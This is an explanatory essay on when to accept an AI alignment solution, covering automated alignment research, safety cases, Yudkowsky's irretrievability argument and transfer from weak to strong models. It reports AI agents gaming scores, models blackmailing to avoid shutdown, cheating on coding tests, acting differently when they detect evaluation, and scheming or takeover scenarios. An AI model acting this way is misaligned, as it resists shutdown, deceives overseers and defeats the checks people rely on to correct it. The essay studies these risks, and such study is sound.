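# Accepting an AI alignment solution: irreversibility and the unequal costs of error

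## What is decided when an alignment solution is accepted?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. The problem exists because developers train a modern system instead of writing out its behaviour line by line. They adjust a very large neural network, using examples and scores for its answers, until it behaves well in the cases they check. They have to infer how it will behave in other cases.

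An alignment solution is a method for making an AI system pursue what people intend, together with the evidence for that method. Examples include a recipe for training data and a scheme in which one AI system supervises another. A method counts as a solution here even if it turns out not to work. Accepting a solution means deciding to rely on it by training a system, deploying it or giving it authority. Researchers can invent a solution and test it for years without anyone accepting it.

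Accepting an alignment solution matters more as AI systems become more capable. If a customer-service chatbot proves badly aligned, its owner can switch it off. Much of the worry concerns superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. If such a system pursued the wrong things, it might be able to stop anyone from correcting it, and the people who had accepted its alignment solution would then have no second attempt.

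### From proposal to use

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an attempt to have one AI model align a stronger one. The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Claude Sonnet 5 had to reduce ten faults in an early checkpoint (a saved, partly trained version) of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher than Sonnet 5 on a general index of capability. The faults included deception, power seeking, agreeing with users to please them, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Sonnet 5 could write new training data but could not change the training procedure. In the study's other experiments, AI agents devised whole training methods, though for much smaller models.

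Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The evidence on each came from Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model stages awkward situations for the model under test and a judge model grades its behavior. The researchers rejected any solution that made one of the ten faults significantly worse, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more likely to notice that it was being tested. The winning solution, a set of about 2,400 training examples, brought the checkpoint to 65% on the audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%.

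That is a lot for two and a half days' work, but it leaves much open. Sonnet 5 was optimising for the audit, so a high score on it is weaker evidence than it looks. Chen and colleagues note that such evaluations are only proxies for misalignment in real use, and they did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training. The AI agents doing the research also cheated occasionally. In the experiments on small models, a monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents re-running an unchanged method so that noise might raise its score. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

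The experiment ended before anyone had to accept anything. If Anthropic wanted to train its next model on this kind of data instead of its own, the decision would fall under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Under the version that took effect in July, the company's experts draft a report on the risks of its models and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and therefore whether development and deployment go ahead. If they approved, the company would train the new model, release it to customers and use it internally, where it might write the training data for the model after it.

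When the two executives approve, the data and audit scores stay the same, but the executives have judged that results from situations where failure is harmless are good enough grounds for relying on the model where failure is not. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains why that judgement is hard to make and to check. Nobody can safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious damage to see whether it does, so researchers measure stand-ins, such as honesty tests or the behaviour of weaker models. Somebody then has to judge how much a stand-in reveals about what the powerful model would do in that position.

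Somebody also has to judge the combined evidence. Ten papers that each give evidence that the next model is safe make a strong case together if they are independent. But if they all share one mistaken assumption about how such models work, they provide little more evidence than a single paper, and the overall verdict can be badly wrong even though each paper reported its own results correctly.

AI authorship makes the reviewer's job harder. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. People reviewing a human colleague's paper usually do both, since they have some reason to believe the colleague was honestly trying to get it right. It is harder to have that confidence in an AI system, so reviewers have to rely more on judging the work itself, in a field whose human experts already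 disagree about which existing research is good.

### The two errors

A solution is sound if it works for the system and the use in question. People can accept or reject a solution without knowing whether it is sound, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The solution is sound | The solution is unsound |
|---|---|---|
| **People accept it** | Correct acceptance: the system does what they intend and they gain its benefits | False acceptance: they rely on a system that pursues something else, and believe it is aligned |
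| **People reject it** | False rejection: they turn down a method that would have worked | Correct rejection: they know they have no solution yet and can keep looking |

False acceptance means relying on a solution that does not work, and the mistaken belief that it works matters as much as the flawed method. Bowkis and colleagues contrast two ways a research programme can fail. It may find no way to align the next model, in which case the researchers know they have failed. Or it may produce a compelling assessment that contains an unnoticed error, and the researchers then deploy a misaligned model with full confidence.

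Something like this already happens on a small scale. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks. Staff had begun limited use of it when it failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI could repair the mistake because it could still withdraw the model from its users. It paused access, built new evaluations and monitoring based on those failures, and then restored limited use.

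False rejection, turning down a solution that would have worked, tends to be harder to detect than false acceptance, because nobody runs the rejected method and sees it succeed. Reducing both errors requires better evidence. With the same evidence, a stricter standard makes false acceptance rarer but false rejection more common, as it does for a regulator who approves medicines.

### Safety cases

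Companies and regulators need a way to present the evidence to the people who decide. The leading candidate is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. The paper uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included the idea in their safety policies.

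A safety case is always made for a particular use of a model. For the imagined successor trained on Sonnet 5's data, the top claim might be that the model will not sabotage research while it works inside the company under monitoring. Narrower claims would support it, such as that the audits covered the kinds of situation the model will meet at work, and that it did not behave well merely because it recognised an audit. The scores are evidence for these claims, and whoever makes the case has to explain why they support them, so that a reviewer can challenge a particular step in the argument.

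Researchers disagree about how well safety cases carry over to AI. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power work with clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that modern AI systems have none of these. Feakins and colleagues instead criticize how AI researchers use safety cases. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the argument. Safety cases for AI tend to start with a finished model in which the developer has looked for problems and found none. Feakins and colleagues warn that this kind of safety case can become "paper safety", a document that merely endorses a decision already made. Their objection is especially strong for alignment, because a model that hides its faults can produce the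 same clean test results as a model that has none.

### Why the question is pressing now

AI systems already do much of the work inside the companies that build them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. However, over the preceding half-year, more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. At Anthropic, Claude writes more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, according to Fortune (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI.

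The companies plan to use this labour for alignment too. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says that it could also be an alignment researcher. The reasoning is that working out how to build a superintelligence safely may take an enormous amount of research, and human researchers are few and slow. Carlsmith therefore argues that people should first aim to build an AI system that safely does alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He reasons that this cannot be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and that the system can then help with the rest of the work.

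Bowkis and colleagues describe the usual plan, which starts with an AI agent that people have confirmed is not scheming, meaning that it is not pursuing a hidden objective. Copies of this agent work with human researchers on techniques for aligning a somewhat more capable successor, and together they estimate the probability that the successor is not scheming either. If the probability is high enough, people deploy the successor, which joins the work on the next model. Humans hand over more of the research at each round. The small steps in capability are meant to keep each new problem within reach of the agents already at work.

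In every round of this plan, people accept a successor model that will help produce the evidence for the next decision. The estimate must therefore cover both the successor's own conduct and whether people will be able to check its research well enough to judge the model that follows. An early error can make the evidence for every later decision unreliable.

For now, people still make the decision, including at OpenAI, where they choose whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. But they will increasingly rely on evidence that AI systems have gathered, analysed and summarised. Anthropic recommends that once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, developers should hold those assessments to very high standards of evidence and take seriously the possibility that the systems have manipulated the evidence. The company offers this as a recommendation for the whole industry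 and says it cannot promise to follow it alone.

### The case for strictness, and what weighs against it

People can usually notice the damage from a mistake about technology, repair it and try again. They may lose that ability if they accept an unsound alignment solution for a system strong enough to resist correction. Rejecting a sound solution also does harm, but the method still exists, and people can return to it with more evidence. If the first error may be final and the second usually is not, people should be more cautious about accepting a solution than about any other step in building such a system, and those who want to rely on the solution should bear the burden of proof.

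The case against thorough checking is that it takes time, and in the meantime people go without the system's benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if that is right, some people will die waiting. Rivals may also go ahead without checking as thoroughly. Anthropic once committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. It has since dropped that commitment, arguing that if a careful developer pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

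People disagree about how much delay the danger justifies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants development to slow down but calls stopping it "both infeasible and undesirable". Eli Lifland (2026) replies for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doubts that AI companies are within a year or two of knowing how to align a superintelligence, even with AI systems speeding up the safety research.

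False rejection would do harm even if there were no time pressure, because a standard that no method could meet rules out sound methods too. What people do instead may also be more dangerous than the solution they rejected. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* calls it hugely risky to hand safety work over to AI systems in a rush and would much prefer more time. But it judges that if developers cannot get that time, handing the work to AI systems only slightly more capable than the job requires is probably the best remaining option. False rejection is a more serious problem when the plan is to automate alignment research. If developers reject a sound method for aligning an AI researcher while work on capabilities continues, they lose labour that might have made the next, stronger system safe, so the error adds to the risk of catastrophe as well as wasting a sound method.

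## Why might there be no second attempt?

The case for strictness depends on the claim that accepting an unsound alignment solution can be an irreversible mistake. The argument for that claim has three premises, and a person can doubt any one of them while accepting the other two.

### From what a system can do to what it chooses

The first premise is that some AI system will eventually be able to disempower humanity if it tries. Writers on AI risk call this ability a decisive strategic advantage, and several systems can hold it together even if none holds it alone. *The Problem*, an essay on extreme risks from AI, gives the usual reason for expecting it, which is that progress does not stop at the human level and a system well beyond that level would outdo people in economic, scientific and military work. In the board game Go, for example, the program AlphaZero surpassed everything people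 had learned after roughly a day of playing against itself.

There may be no clear moment when a system gains the advantage. A takeover attempt's probability of success would rise with each generation of systems, so developers could build the first dangerous system without knowing it.

The second premise is that people are safe from a takeover, whatever an AI system's motives, only while the system is too weak to carry one out. Once it is strong enough, their safety depends on its choosing not to try, and so on whether the alignment solution got its motives right.

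The third premise is that a bad choice at that stage would leave nobody able to correct the error. To correct an AI system, people have to notice the fault, switch the system off and retrain it, which they can do only while they still have the power to. If all three premises hold, accepting a solution for such a system is a critical try, meaning an attempt whose failure rules out another.

Carlsmith doubts that the first premise has to come true. He thinks people should try to keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single AI system, so that none ever holds a decisive strategic advantage. He expects it to be harder to stop a group of systems from holding one jointly.

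The third premise depends on how the alignment fails. A system that schemes to gain power could make the failure permanent. A system that has learned to earn high scores in unintended ways, or that behaves erratically in unfamiliar situations, might do a lot of damage but still leave people in charge. A takeover attempt could also fail if the system moved too early, and the failure would warn people. So the argument covers only some alignment failures, and how worrying it is depends partly on how often a failed solution produces a system that seeks power and is capable enough to get it.

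### Yudkowsky's two statements of the argument

The best-known version of this argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2022 he published *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 points about why he expects artificial general intelligence to kill everyone. In the third, he argues that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try" at running an AI system at a dangerous level of intelligence, meaning a level at which an unaligned system would kill everybody. One of his examples is a system that could get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the computers it hacked.

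Yudkowsky grants that researchers can first gather many kinds of information from weaker systems. But he writes that with more powerful systems, "we can no longer update on sufficiently catastrophic errors", and he thinks most of the danger comes from this. To show why, he imagines that people could go back four years each time an AI system destroyed everything. He thinks that with unlimited retries, they would work out within a century which alignment ideas succeed.

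Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He would also accept a system that could do something decisive for the world's safety and had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, because he thinks almost all of the difficulty lies in getting even that far.

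In May 2026 Yudkowsky restated the argument in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He wrote it because he thought people kept misunderstanding the phrase "one shot". He rejects the interpretation that a superintelligence would win in an instant, and also the interpretation that experiments on weaker systems teach nothing, so that researchers would have to work everything out from theory. The phrase also has an unrelated meaning in machine learning, where it refers to learning a task from a single example. He suggests "irretrievability" instead.

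The restated claim is only that a sufficiently bad failure with superintelligence could not be undone, although many smaller ones could. Yudkowsky compares such a failure to gambler's ruin, in which a gambler who keeps betting everything can reach zero and then has nothing left to stake, however good the next bet looks.

### Three projects that could not start again

Yudkowsky cites two space missions and a war to support the claim. In each, capable people had prepared for trouble and had a reason to think they could handle it.

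NASA's Viking 1 lander worked on the surface of Mars for six years. Nobody could repair it in person, so its engineers had built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to stop its ageing battery from draining too far. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so no correction could reach the lander.

The engineers could fix mistakes on the lander over a radio link, until a mistake destroyed the link. The link had made the lander easier to repair, but the lander was still just as far away. Yudkowsky compares this to the wings of an aeroplane, which hold it up without making it weightless. Developers who plan to retrain or shut down a flawed AI system are in a similar position. Their plan works only while the system lets them carry it out, and a system with the wrong aims may have reasons to stop them.

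Better testing on Earth might have caught the Viking error, so the error is weak evidence that such mistakes are unavoidable. But the engineers were short of time, because draining the battery completely would have ruined it. Developers who find a fault in a system already in use may have to repair it under similar time pressure.

NASA launched the $813 million Mars Observer probe in September 1992 and lost contact with it eleven months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapour leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes during the flight and exploded when the spacecraft readied its engine.

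NASA had flown earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers and knew the relevant physics almost exactly. Yudkowsky thinks this is why the mission came so close to working. But no test on the ground had reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity. He adds that the engineers understood their probe far better than anyone understands what happens inside today's AI models. He also thinks the change from AI systems too weak to take over to one that could is much bigger than the change from a test chamber to space. This last claim is the most disputable part of his case, since it depends on how well experience with weaker systems applies to stronger ones.

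After the First World War, France built the Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications along its eastern border. France left the forested Ardennes lightly protected because its commanders thought a German army would need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through, which would give them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans got through faster than that, and France fell within weeks.

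Yudkowsky uses the German invasion of France to answer people who take comfort in gradual change. The invasion was gradual in that divisions crossed the border one after another, but France could not learn from the first how this war worked and build a better defensive line before the second arrived. Gradual change helps only if people can respond faster than the danger grows.

Several readers objected that this account repeats a popular misunderstanding, because the Maginot Line was meant to push any German attack north into the Low Countries, where the French army could meet it. The National Interest's *Your History Book Is Wrong* explains that the forts let France guard the German border with second-rate troops and send its best ones into Belgium. The Germans attacked between the forts and the troops in Belgium. TheCollector's *Why Did the Maginot Line Fail to Stop the 1940 Invasion* says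 they broke through at Sedan, where France had posted reservists with outdated equipment, and then raced to the English Channel, splitting the Allied armies.

The Maginot Line therefore did roughly what France had built it to do, and France lost anyway. This arguably makes the case more relevant to alignment, because a safeguard can work as designed while the plan around it fails. Yudkowsky's main point still holds after the correction, since French commanders had ignored war games suggesting that Germany might come through the Ardennes, and they had no chance to reconsider afterwards.

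A stronger objection is that Germany also had only one attempt, and its plan worked. Having only one attempt therefore cannot by itself explain why the other side failed.

A reader of the essay described all three cases in terms of control theory, the study of how to keep a system on course. Staying on course depends on how fast the system drifts compared with how fast someone can correct it. Controllers lost all ability to correct Viking 1. On Mars Observer, no sensor showed the drift. French commanders underestimated the enemy's speed and overestimated their own. AI adds a further difficulty because a capable system could deliberately hide its drift and interfere with the correction.

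### Why small recoverable errors are not enough

Yudkowsky argues that a project can get many tries at its parts but only one as a whole. He is answering the objection that most errors with AI will be recoverable, since developers will catch bad behaviour and fix it, and that the whole project therefore gets many tries. The founders of a shoe company can redesign a shoe many times, but they usually get one chance to make the company succeed before the money runs out. Similarly, Mars Observer's team no doubt fixed many faults before the one that ended the mission.

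He gives the same answer to more elaborate plans, such as building several superintelligences so that each restrains the others. That might be a good reason to expect success, but if the whole arrangement fails, nobody gets to try a different one. Everything people put in place before the crucial moment therefore counts as one attempt.

The logic is sound, and recoverable errors cannot make the final step recoverable. But people learn from those errors, which can make the final step much more likely to succeed. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher who had criticised the 2022 list, made this point in a reply to the 2026 essay. He agrees that there will be critical tries, but expects that research on weaker systems, and useful work by those systems, can substantially lower the chance of catastrophe. He thinks Yudkowsky has not engaged with the best reasons for expecting this.

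### When a critical try is worth worrying about

Carlsmith points out that critical tries are common, in the sense that any act resting on an assumption is one if being wrong would be disastrous. Someone who drinks from a newly opened bottle of water assumes that it contains no deadly poison, and would not survive to learn from the mistake if it did. People don't worry about this because the assumption is almost certainly true.

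Even when failure would mean extinction, the lack of a second attempt is alarming only if failure is reasonably likely. A small scientific experiment near a supervolcano might in principle set off an eruption that kills everyone. If existing evidence makes that extremely unlikely, researchers need not cancel the experiment just because nobody could learn from the error.

Carlsmith's point also applies to claims about a model's abilities. Developers may argue that a model is safe because it could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. When lives depend on that claim, relying on it is also a critical try. The safety case can fail because the developers underestimated the model, even if they never assumed it was aligned.

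People sometimes get hard things right on the first try. Carlsmith gives the moon landing as an example, and attributes such successes to earlier work in lower-stakes settings that resemble the real one closely enough to justify confidence. But the Soviet Union's moon rocket, the N1, failed on all four of its flights.

A former aerospace engineer who replied to Yudkowsky used cubesats to give a rough failure rate for beginners. Until about 2009, around half of these small satellites, which are built from off-the-shelf parts and often by universities, never made contact after launch or went silent within days. The rate later fell to about 20%, partly because new teams could buy types of parts that had already flown on other teams' satellites. Other teams could still try after one team's cubesat failed, but no team could try again after a misaligned superintelligence took over.

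The phrase "getting it right" can also be misleading about what the outcome depends on. Suppose developers cannot tell whether a model is scheming. If their kind of training hardly ever produces schemers, accepting the model would turn out well however careless they were. But their training may produce schemers often, and they do not know which is true when they decide. If they accept the model and nothing goes wrong, they may have been skilful or merely lucky, so one success would be poor evidence that their standard was strict enough for the next model.

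### One try, several or many?

The phrase "one try" has at least two other readings, and one critic has argued against both. On the first, everyone will die if the first general AI system humanity builds is misaligned. The critic rejects this because existing systems were already fairly general and still far too weak to disempower anyone. The critic expects developers to have many chances to align general systems before one becomes that strong, and to learn something from each that helps with the next.

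The second reading is that the decision to deploy AI widely is irreversible. The critic accepts that this may be true but does not think it sets AI apart. Nobody could now roll back electricity or the internet either, and every decision is trivially irreversible because nobody can travel back in time. This general kind of irreversibility does not support any particular policy on AI.

Yudkowsky means the first system that is dangerous enough, however many general systems came before it. The critic anticipates this and answers that such a system would be the last try, not the first, and would hardly be humanity's own, since AI systems would have done much of the work. Both points may be true, but the label makes little difference to acceptance. Someone would still decide to rely on the system, and if that decision was wrong, nobody could make it again. The critic's stronger point is that people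 can learn a great deal beforehand.

One reader of the 2026 essay wondered whether "one-shot" adds anything, given that extinction is always irreversible. Another answered by comparing an asteroid heading for Earth. If a mission to deflect it fails, people can send a second one if there is still time, so the main constraint is time. Launching a superintelligence is different because the launch itself may prevent any further attempt, for example by killing the people who would make it. Unlike an asteroid, a misaligned superintelligence also arrives only if somebody builds it, though the builder may be a rival.

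Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, also replying to the essay, distinguishes "first" from "critical" in the phrase "first critical try". A try is critical if failure would be unacceptable. It is a first try to the extent that it differs from earlier ones in ways that matter. If ten identical capsules have already made the trip to the space station safely, sending new astronauts in an eleventh is critical for them but hardly a first try. People could therefore make an AI decision safer by rehearsing it under conditions very close to the real ones, or by adding safeguards so that a failure would no longer be catastrophic.

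Kokotajlo expects several first critical tries, since each generation of AI systems may build the next and a misaligned one could appear at any stage. If two tries each carry an independent one-in-three chance of failure, the probability of getting through both is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, which leaves about a 56% chance that at least one fails.

If the tries never stopped, the risk from each one would have to shrink fast for there to be any chance of surviving them all. If it starts at 10% and halves each time, the chance of surviving for ever is about 81%. If the risks are instead 1/10, 1/20, 1/30, 1/40 and so on, they shrink too slowly, and the chance is zero. Kokotajlo expects the series to end, because he thinks AI systems will eventually find a way of aligning their successors that keeps working, provided people get safely through the generations before that.

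### The stakes and the odds

The risk in accepting a solution is p × L, where p is the probability that the solution fails disastrously and L is how much would be lost. If the failure can't be undone, L is enormous, because the people affected lose everything they would have gained from later attempts as well as what the failure destroys directly. The size of L is reason enough that nobody should accept a solution for a system that could fail this way as casually as they would approve a software update.

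It does not show how large p is. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a review of Yudkowsky's 2022 list, grants that failing to align an arbitrarily powerful AI would be fatal, but objects that his case relies mostly on vague phrases such as "dangerous level of intelligence". Whether AI companies can succeed by advancing in small steps depends on how powerful a system they can build before their safety methods fail, and the review finds no answer to this in the list.

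Kokotajlo attributes much of the risk to problems other than having a single first critical try. If the only problems were that and people's usual optimism about their own projects, he would put the chance of failure at about one in three. For the companies' current plans, he puts it at 80% or 90%. The difference comes from the prospect of several critical tries, secrecy, poor understanding of AI systems and, most of all, the race between companies. His overall estimate of catastrophe is lower because governments might still agree on rules that remove some of these problems. Someone who expects such rules could accept Yudkowsky's whole argument about irretrievability and still expect the critical try to succeed.

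## Can tests on weaker systems show that a solution will hold for stronger ones?

Developers can test an alignment solution only on the systems they have, and so far those systems have been too weak to take over. Yudkowsky and his critics agree that developers can learn something from such tests, but disagree about whether it is enough to show that a solution will hold for stronger systems.

A behaviour generalises when a model learns it in one setting and shows it in another. A solution for a powerful system requires two kinds of generalisation. The model has to behave well in situations that its training did not include, and the method has to keep working when developers apply it to a more capable model. A result can support one of these without showing the other.

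### Why small steps might be enough

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, briefly made the case for transfer in a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky. He agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but argued that they can still learn from experiments and failures beforehand. He expected ordinary research methods to teach them a lot. Sam Marks's 2026 reply relies on the same expectation.

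A fuller version appears in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a response to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The post's author thinks an AI takeover is plausible and objects only to the book's near-certainty. In the post's summary of the book's argument, developers train AI systems on tasks they can grade, in situations where the systems cannot cause a disaster. The systems later become far more capable and gain options they never had in training, such as replacing people with puppets that praise the systems. Developers could not have rewarded the systems during training for declining those options.

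The author first replies that instruction-following might generalise that far. Models trained to follow instructions in a narrow area, such as answering questions in English, have also followed instructions about programming or in other languages. A model has already learned the concept of following instructions from its earlier training text, so a little more training is enough to get the model to follow them.

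The author also disputes a popular analogy that uses evolution as a warning about training. Evolution shaped people to have children, and people then invented contraception. The author replies that most people still want children, and usually their own rather than those of a genetically superior donor, so evolution's goal has survived an enormous change of circumstances fairly well. This is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks failure is certain, but it would be worrying if an AI's goals survived only fairly well in a critical try.

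The post's better argument is that nobody needs to rely on such a large jump. It describes a "god emperor test", which an AI system passes if it would keep democratic institutions in charge even when given absolute power. Most people would fail this test, and the first AI systems useful for research need not pass it either. Suppose developers have an agent that reliably follows instructions on research tasks that take a human expert 12 months. They could ask it to build an agent they can trust with 24-month tasks, then ask that agent to build one they can trust in other fields, such as diplomacy. After many rounds, the latest system might pass the test that the first would have failed.

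An agent could supervise a more capable successor by checking its work against known answers. For example, it could collect hard forecasting questions from historical records, hide the outcomes from the successor and grade the successor's predictions against them. Many copies of the weaker agent could also work together to grade one piece of the successor's work.

The author argues that this does more than split one huge change into many small ones, because the supervisors improve along with the systems they supervise. No generation has to align something vastly smarter than itself. The round-by-round plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe relies on the same reasoning, which requires each generation to make the next at least as trustworthy as itself. The author hopes for a "basin" in which partly aligned systems build better aligned ones. If each generation is instead slightly less trustworthy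 than the last, the process reaches the same bad outcome, only more slowly.

The process may also be hard to start, because an agent may already be scheming by the time it can do a year's research. One commenter on the post pointed out that Claude still cheated on programming tasks that take an hour. A reviewer can check automatically whether a model has tampered with the tests in a programming task, but nobody has an equally simple check for whether a proposed change to an AI system will make it more trustworthy.

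### The option that a safe test leaves out

Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls situations in which an AI system really could succeed at going rogue "dangerous inputs". His plan begins with getting a system to follow instructions on safe inputs, where going rogue could not succeed. Developers can study as many safe inputs as they like, but testing a dangerous one would itself be a critical try. If they only pretend to give the system an opportunity to go rogue, the input is still safe, and developers learn only how the system behaves in an imitation of a dangerous situation.

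The argument against applying results from weaker systems to stronger ones is that a system may behave differently once it is able to seize power. A weak system may behave well because its training gave it the right aims, or because misbehaviour would gain it nothing. Both explanations predict good results until the system could gain from misbehaving, so more tests of the same kind cannot show which is correct.

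*If anyone builds it* replies that even an early AI doing AI research might be able to gain power by secretly training its successors to obey it. But to do so, it would have to disobey instructions on a research task much like those it was trained on. A dangerous opportunity can therefore arise in a familiar situation, where the AI's training should still have some influence on its behavior.

This reply works against the fear that a system will behave unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings. It works less well against the fear that the system understood its position all along and has been waiting. The author thinks it could go either way whether systems scheme by default.

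Yudkowsky and Soares say in their book that an AI system able to solve the alignment of superintelligence would have to surpass humanity's geniuses, and would by then be too dangerous to trust. The post's author thinks agents that can handle one-year research tasks would be enough, perhaps with thousands working together. Much of the dispute depends on how capable the system must be. If expert-level systems can do the work, developers mostly need to trust systems similar to ones they can study. But if it takes something much smarter, they have to trust a dangerous system before it has helped them find a way to make it safe.

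### What carried over in Anthropic's experiments

Some of the best evidence on transfer comes from research into why models misbehaved. In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4 models, sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that a gap in safety training was largely responsible. Nearly all of that training had consisted of conversations, and the good behaviour it produced did not carry over reliably when a model had a goal and tools to pursue it.

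They then looked for training that would carry over. They retrained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of fictional scenario: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The most obvious approach was to train it on about 10,000 scenarios that closely resembled the test, in which the assistant resists temptation. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

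Their most striking result was that training the model to give good advice improved how it acted when it faced temptation itself. In the training examples, which looked little like the test, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the assistant answers thoughtfully without having to act. Three million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations helped as much as about 85 million tokens of scenarios that closely matched the test. The model also did better on a broader automated audit.

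In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about AI characters who behave admirably, also reduced blackmail, from 65% to 19%. With a smaller type of model, the gains lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score for each attempt. But that practice was meant to make the model harmless. A harder test would have been training for raw ability, which makes up much of a frontier model's training.

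The same research describes a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, that Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from that training, the model still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who relied on the blackmail score alone would have accepted a solution that fixed only the symptom. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

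This is evidence that values can carry over from one kind of situation to another, but it is much weaker evidence that they will carry over to stronger systems. Anthropic has used the techniques in every model since Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements, but Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence of how the techniques scale.

The experiments on small models that accompanied Sonnet 5's alignment work test the effect of scale more directly. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that the best methods their AI agents found also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had practised on. They tested this for ten faults. A developer could reasonably expect such a method to keep working after a modest increase in size. However, none of the larger models had options that the smaller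 one lacked, so the result provides little evidence about dangerous inputs.

A method can also depend on details that nobody thought to vary. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had models read different documents about how they were supposed to behave, before giving them the usual alignment training. Two models could then come out of identical alignment training with different values. Developers can use this to improve behaviour by choosing better documents, but a set of training examples that worked on one model may not work on the next if the next has read different documents.

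Lindsey (2026), whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside AI models, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". In the same document, *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey added that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Lindsey's statement is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*. Kutasov and colleagues tried many kinds of training and reported the ones that worked surprisingly well, and their first attempt barely generalised. The two accounts suggest that training can generalise well, but that developers cannot assume it will. Kutasov and colleagues found out which training generalised by testing models in situations it had not covered. For a system that could take over, developers would need to test how it behaves when it has a real chance to do so, and they cannot safely create that situation.

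### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's knowledge that it is being tested, can make even a test that resembles real use misleading. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes it from evaluation invariance, which means behaving the same way whether or not one expects to be tested. Awareness does not make a test misleading if the model is also invariant.

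Evaluation awareness is now common. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of the runs in one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). This figure doesn't measure how often the model changed its behaviour as a result, since a model can consider the possibility and dismiss it, or accept it and carry on as before.

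Anthropic's own measure is more relevant because it covers whether awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice. An investigator uses tools that read the model's internal activity to examine the record of each automated audit, and a judge then scores whether this happened. The judge found that it had in 43% of the audit records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, cheema reports. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or even whether it got better or worse. Without that information, readers cannot tell how much to discount the results.

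Some experiments suggest that awareness of being tested makes models look safer than they are. Marius Hobbhahn leads Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), he reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed this awareness and decreased when they added it. This is better evidence than a simple count because the researchers changed the awareness themselves and observed the effect.

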